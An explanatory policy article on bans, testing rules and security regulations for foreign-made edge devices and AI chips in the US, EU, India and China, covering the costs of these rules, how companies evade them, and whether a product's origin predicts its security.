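RISC-V, the open instruction standard, also solves only part of the software problem. Developers can move ordinary programs between RISC-V chips from different companies fairly easily, but most of the AI model runs on the accelerator, which may have its own private instructions and compiler. Two cameras with RISC-V processors could therefore need different versions of the same model, even if one foundry made both chips.

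## Do bans on foreign suppliers make devices safer?

Few buyers can trace every supplier or inspect a chip, so governments increasingly decide for them which products they may buy. Some rules exclude products because of where they come from, some require laboratory tests, and others make manufacturers responsible for security. A ban can keep out a supplier that a hostile government could command, but no study has measured whether bans reduce attacks or data leaks.

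| Rule | What it requires | Edge devices it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers avoid certain hardware and software linked to China or Russia | Connectivity units and automated-driving software in passenger cars | Software ban from model year 2027, hardware ban from 2030 |
| Section 5949 (US) | Federal agencies avoid chips from three Chinese companies | Electronic products sold to federal agencies | Takes effect in December 2027 |
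| FCC Covered List (US) | The FCC refuses to approve new models of listed equipment | Some companies' cameras, and foreign-made drones, home routers, grid inverters and mobile robots | In force and expanding |
| EU proposal on high-risk suppliers | Operators keep these suppliers out of key systems | Key equipment in sectors such as telecoms, energy and transport | Under negotiation |
| India's camera rule | Manufacturers submit hardware, software and source code for testing | Security cameras | In force since April 2025 |
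| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers design products securely, fix flaws and report attacks | Most connected products, but not cars or medical devices | Reporting since September 2026, other duties from December 2027 |

### What counts as foreign?

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bans Chinese- and Russian-linked software for automated driving and for a car's outside connections, along with the hardware for those connections. It doesn't cover firmware, cameras or the AI accelerator that recognises pedestrians, unless the accelerator is part of the connectivity unit. It also doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as the buses Ruter tested.

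Section 5949, part of a defence law passed in December 2022, will bar federal agencies from buying products with chips from SMIC or from two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. A town could still buy a camera with an SMIC chip. Suppliers to federal agencies may struggle to prove they comply, because many don't know which foundry made their chips.

The FCC's Covered List affects far more products, because almost every electronic device needs FCC approval before it can go on sale in the United States. The list originally named companies. It covers all telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese makers, are covered only for certain uses, such as public safety and guarding critical infrastructure. A junction camera that raises an alarm when someone is lying in the road would probably count as public-safety equipment.

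In December 2025 the FCC began listing categories of foreign-made products, regardless of which company makes them. It started with drones and their critical components, which include sensors and cameras, according to Mondaq's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. It added home routers in March 2026, and power inverters and mobile robots in July. It has not yet listed street cameras as a separate category.

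Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that a product is not considered "foreign-produced" if it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of its component cost, with an exception for some off-the-shelf products. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot assembled in Ohio from $600 of domestic parts and $400 of Japanese parts would count as foreign unless the exception applied, because domestic parts make up only 60% of the cost. A robot designed in California and assembled in Taiwan would also count as foreign.

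Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but they must disclose their parts and suppliers and commit to a plan for making the product in the United States. The exemptions also mix security with industrial policy. The Pentagon exempted some drones because of their "rigorous security testing", according to Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination*. But it exempted some inverters because they qualify for a domestic production tax credit (FCC, 2026), which is no evidence that their firmware is secure.

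Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also refused to approve devices that contain certain parts from companies named on the list. The rule covers any component that generates timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles a second and uses digital techniques, which includes every SoC and accelerator. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC has already barred two products that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Chips from Chinese companies that are not on the list are still allowed.

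The component rule leaves out firmware and other software, which the FCC considered too difficult to police for now. A listed company could therefore still write firmware for another company's chip. The FCC is also considering how to define who "produced" a device. Eagle Electronics, an American module company, wants an exemption for foreign designs if a US company controls the design and signs the firmware. Its competitor Telit Cinterion wants the definition to include anyone who signs the firmware, runs the update service or holds the keys. Either proposal would tie the rule more closely to who can change a device after its sale.

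The European Commission's January 2026 proposal targets suppliers to critical infrastructure. It would give mobile network operators at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key equipment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). It would affect a town's camera only if the EU classed the camera as key equipment.

The original proposal would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Le Monde Informatique reports that member states have dropped this part because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. The EU could still restrict individual companies such as Huawei.

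### Testing products and holding manufacturers responsible

India's camera rule applies to manufacturers from every country. Approved laboratories check, for example, whether a camera has open debugging ports, has its own secret keys and rejects unsigned firmware. The results are much better evidence of a camera's security than its country of assembly.

Testing also takes time. Reuters reported in late May 2025, seven weeks after India's rule took effect, that laboratories had finished testing only 35 of 342 applications. Just one of the 35 came from a foreign company. The rule also doesn't treat applicants from all countries the same. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its application had stalled because officials wanted more details about its two contract manufacturers in China. According to Reuters, the laboratory told Xiaomi that this requirement applied to applicants from countries that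 share a land border with India.

A laboratory that reads a camera's source code can find mistakes that ordinary tests miss, provided it also confirms that the firmware matches that code. But the manufacturer may release an unexamined update the following month. Manufacturers also worry about giving their source code to a government, since officials or thieves could search it for flaws to exploit.

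The EU's Cyber Resilience Act relies less on tests before sale, and most manufacturers can assess their own products. From December 2027, manufacturers must ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, use secure default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. That minimum is short for a camera that a town may keep for fifteen years.

The act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. For serious security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final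 report is due within a month.

These reports could eventually provide much better data on which products attackers exploit. But they will miss many weaknesses, because the reporting duty doesn't cover flaws that only researchers know about, such as the one ONEKEY reported to NVIDIA in May.

The Cyber Resilience Act protects better against careless manufacturers than against hostile governments. A company could meet all the Act's requirements and still sign a malicious update if its government ordered it to. A ban on that company would remove this risk, but it would not stop a town from buying a badly secured camera from another supplier.

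### Location checks and kill switches

Governments also disagree about whether chips should contain controls that work after export. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The act would require exporters to have a way to verify where these chips are.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself. The last option resembles attestation with a stopwatch. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be:

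maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Someone who had copied the chip's secret key could still answer from another place.

None of the three options for locating a chip can switch it off. China nevertheless treated the proposals as a warning. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a data-centre chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American AI experts considered the technology for location tracking and remote shutdown of NVIDIA's chips mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

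NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers found weaknesses in that chip. Reber said a kill switch differs from the feature that lets phone owners locate or erase a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use that feature.

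The argument is strong against a shutdown command that the owner can't disable. If an attacker obtained the key, one command could stop every chip of that type, and nobody could patch a mechanism built into the silicon. The argument is weaker against location checks, which can run in replaceable software and don't have to give the server any control over the chip. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built optional location software.

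The industry still disputes whether compulsory checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

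Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. By 8 December the House had added the act to its annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

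The act targets chips that already need an export licence because of their performance, so it would leave out today's edge chips. US export rules, as of 2025, score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres escape the main AI chip controls if they score below 4,800:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | Score |
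|---|---|---|---|
| Hailo-8 | 26 | 8 | 208 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 138 | 8 | 1,104 |
| Jetson Thor | 1,035 | 4 | 4,140 |

A successor to Jetson Thor that was only 16% faster would exceed the limit unless the government raised it. Makers of robots and vehicles might then have to verify where their products are, which would be difficult for devices that work offline because a chip can't respond to a server without a connection.

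China has its own limits on foreign chips. In May 2023, after a security review, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory maker Micron, but it published no details of the problems it said it had found. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Reuters reported in November that it had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. These limits mostly affect data centres, but the Micron ban can also affect edge devices such as cameras and industrial computers, because they contain memory.

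### The cost of bans, and ways around them

Bans are expensive if operators have to remove equipment they already own. The US programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in small telecoms networks needed about $4.98 billion. Congress first provided $1.9 billion and added the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four years after it passed the law that created the programme. The programme covered mobile network equipment, and no comparable figure exists for edge AI devices.

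The FCC has mostly avoided this cost by restricting only new models. Owners can keep their devices, and shops can still sell models that are already approved, so a ban may have little effect for years. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that supports wider bans, says that thousands of approved devices in the United States still contain components from listed companies. In July 2026 the FCC proposed ending imports and sales of approved drones and cameras from nine companies. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) notes that owners could still use theirs.

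Restricting only new models could make devices less secure, because a manufacturer that can't get a new router approved may keep selling an old design with weaker protection. The FCC's October 2025 rules would also have blocked security updates for approved drones and routers that were later added to the list. The FCC had to waive the rules, and the waivers now run until 2029. It has also let several companies change parts in approved home routers for a year because of shortages.

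Estimates of the total cost vary widely and come from interested parties. The FCC expects its July 2026 rules to cost up to $300 million at first and $40 million a year after that, but these figures cover only adding approval numbers to online shop listings. It gave no estimate for redesigning devices, though it expects few companies to have to do so. The trade group CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 additions and restrictions will cost $5.3 billion over five years, or $7.7 billion if the FCC adopts its further proposals. CCIA opposes broad restrictions, so it has a reason to choose high estimates.

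The FCC's cost-benefit table gives no number for the benefits under "quantitative". In the text, the FCC argues that preventing 1% of malicious cyber activity would save hundreds of millions of dollars, citing a White House estimate that such activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. It offers no evidence that the rules would prevent 1%. If CCIA's figure of $5.3 billion is right, the restrictions cost $1.06 billion a year and would have to prevent between 1% and 1.9% of the estimated damage to pay for themselves, but nobody knows whether they do.

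Companies can also evade bans by relabelling products. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that flaws in doorbell cameras from the Chinese brand Eken let hackers watch people's video. Twelve days later, a company called Converge Beauty obtained FCC approval for electrically identical cameras, with paperwork that Eken employees had signed. The FCC had not banned Eken, but a banned company could try the same thing. The FCC has no quick way to find every brand name a company uses to sell the same device.

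In July 2026 the FCC accused another company, Odyssey Robot, of falsely claiming that it made its drones in the United States. The FCC noticed only because Odyssey had voluntarily named an American assembler, which denied building the drones. Requiring an HBOM would make such claims easier to check, but a dishonest company can also falsify its list of parts.

### Is origin a good guide to security?

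A supplier's origin is useful mainly as a quick sign of who could order it to misuse its access. A buyer can look up a company's headquarters in minutes, whereas taking a chip apart takes weeks and might still miss a Trojan. Tests are least reliable against a capable, hostile manufacturer, which can hide a trigger or send a malicious update after the tests. A government that expects a conflict with another state may reasonably avoid relying on that state's companies for cameras at military bases, even if it has found nothing wrong with the cameras.

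But a device's country of origin is weak evidence of whether it has ordinary security flaws. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in Hikvision cameras that let attackers take full control without a password. A year later, more than 80,000 cameras still lacked the fix. Also in 2021, hackers used an exposed administrator account to reach about 150,000 cameras from Verkada, an American company. A ban on Chinese cameras would have protected a buyer from the Hikvision flaw but not from the Verkada breach.

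The router ban has a similar weakness. Morrison Foerster reports that officials justified it partly by citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had targeted American infrastructure. But when US authorities disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used, they found that most were old models from Cisco and NetGear, both American brands. The attackers got in because the manufacturers no longer issued updates for these models, so requiring manufacturers to provide updates for longer would have addressed the problem more directly.

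Counting published flaws by vendor doesn't show which country's products are safer. A company with millions of cameras attracts more researchers than a small one, and a company that reports its own flaws will seem worse than one that hides them. In a fairer study, laboratories would test randomly chosen cameras with similar features and prices, without knowing who made them. Nobody has published such a comparison of edge AI devices.

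Bans based on place of manufacture also treat allies and adversaries alike. Project DISCO, a blog run by CCIA, attributes about $4.4 billion in costs over five years to these rules and argues that products from close allies don't carry the same risk. This is a fair point about foreign control, since who signs a robot's firmware matters more than where the robot is assembled. A blanket ban makes more sense as a way to build up domestic factories. That could help with shortages, but it is a different goal from security.

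In the short term, bans can make shortages worse by reducing the number of suppliers. If buyers moved all of SMIC's business to the other foundries in proportion to their size, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from about 5,354 to about 5,950.

Bans by rival governments can together leave a device maker with few memory suppliers. From December 2027, a company that sells industrial computers to US federal agencies can't use memory from CXMT in them. If it also sells to operators of critical infrastructure in China, it can't use Micron's memory in those computers. To sell one design to both, it would have to rely mostly on two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, when memory is already scarce.
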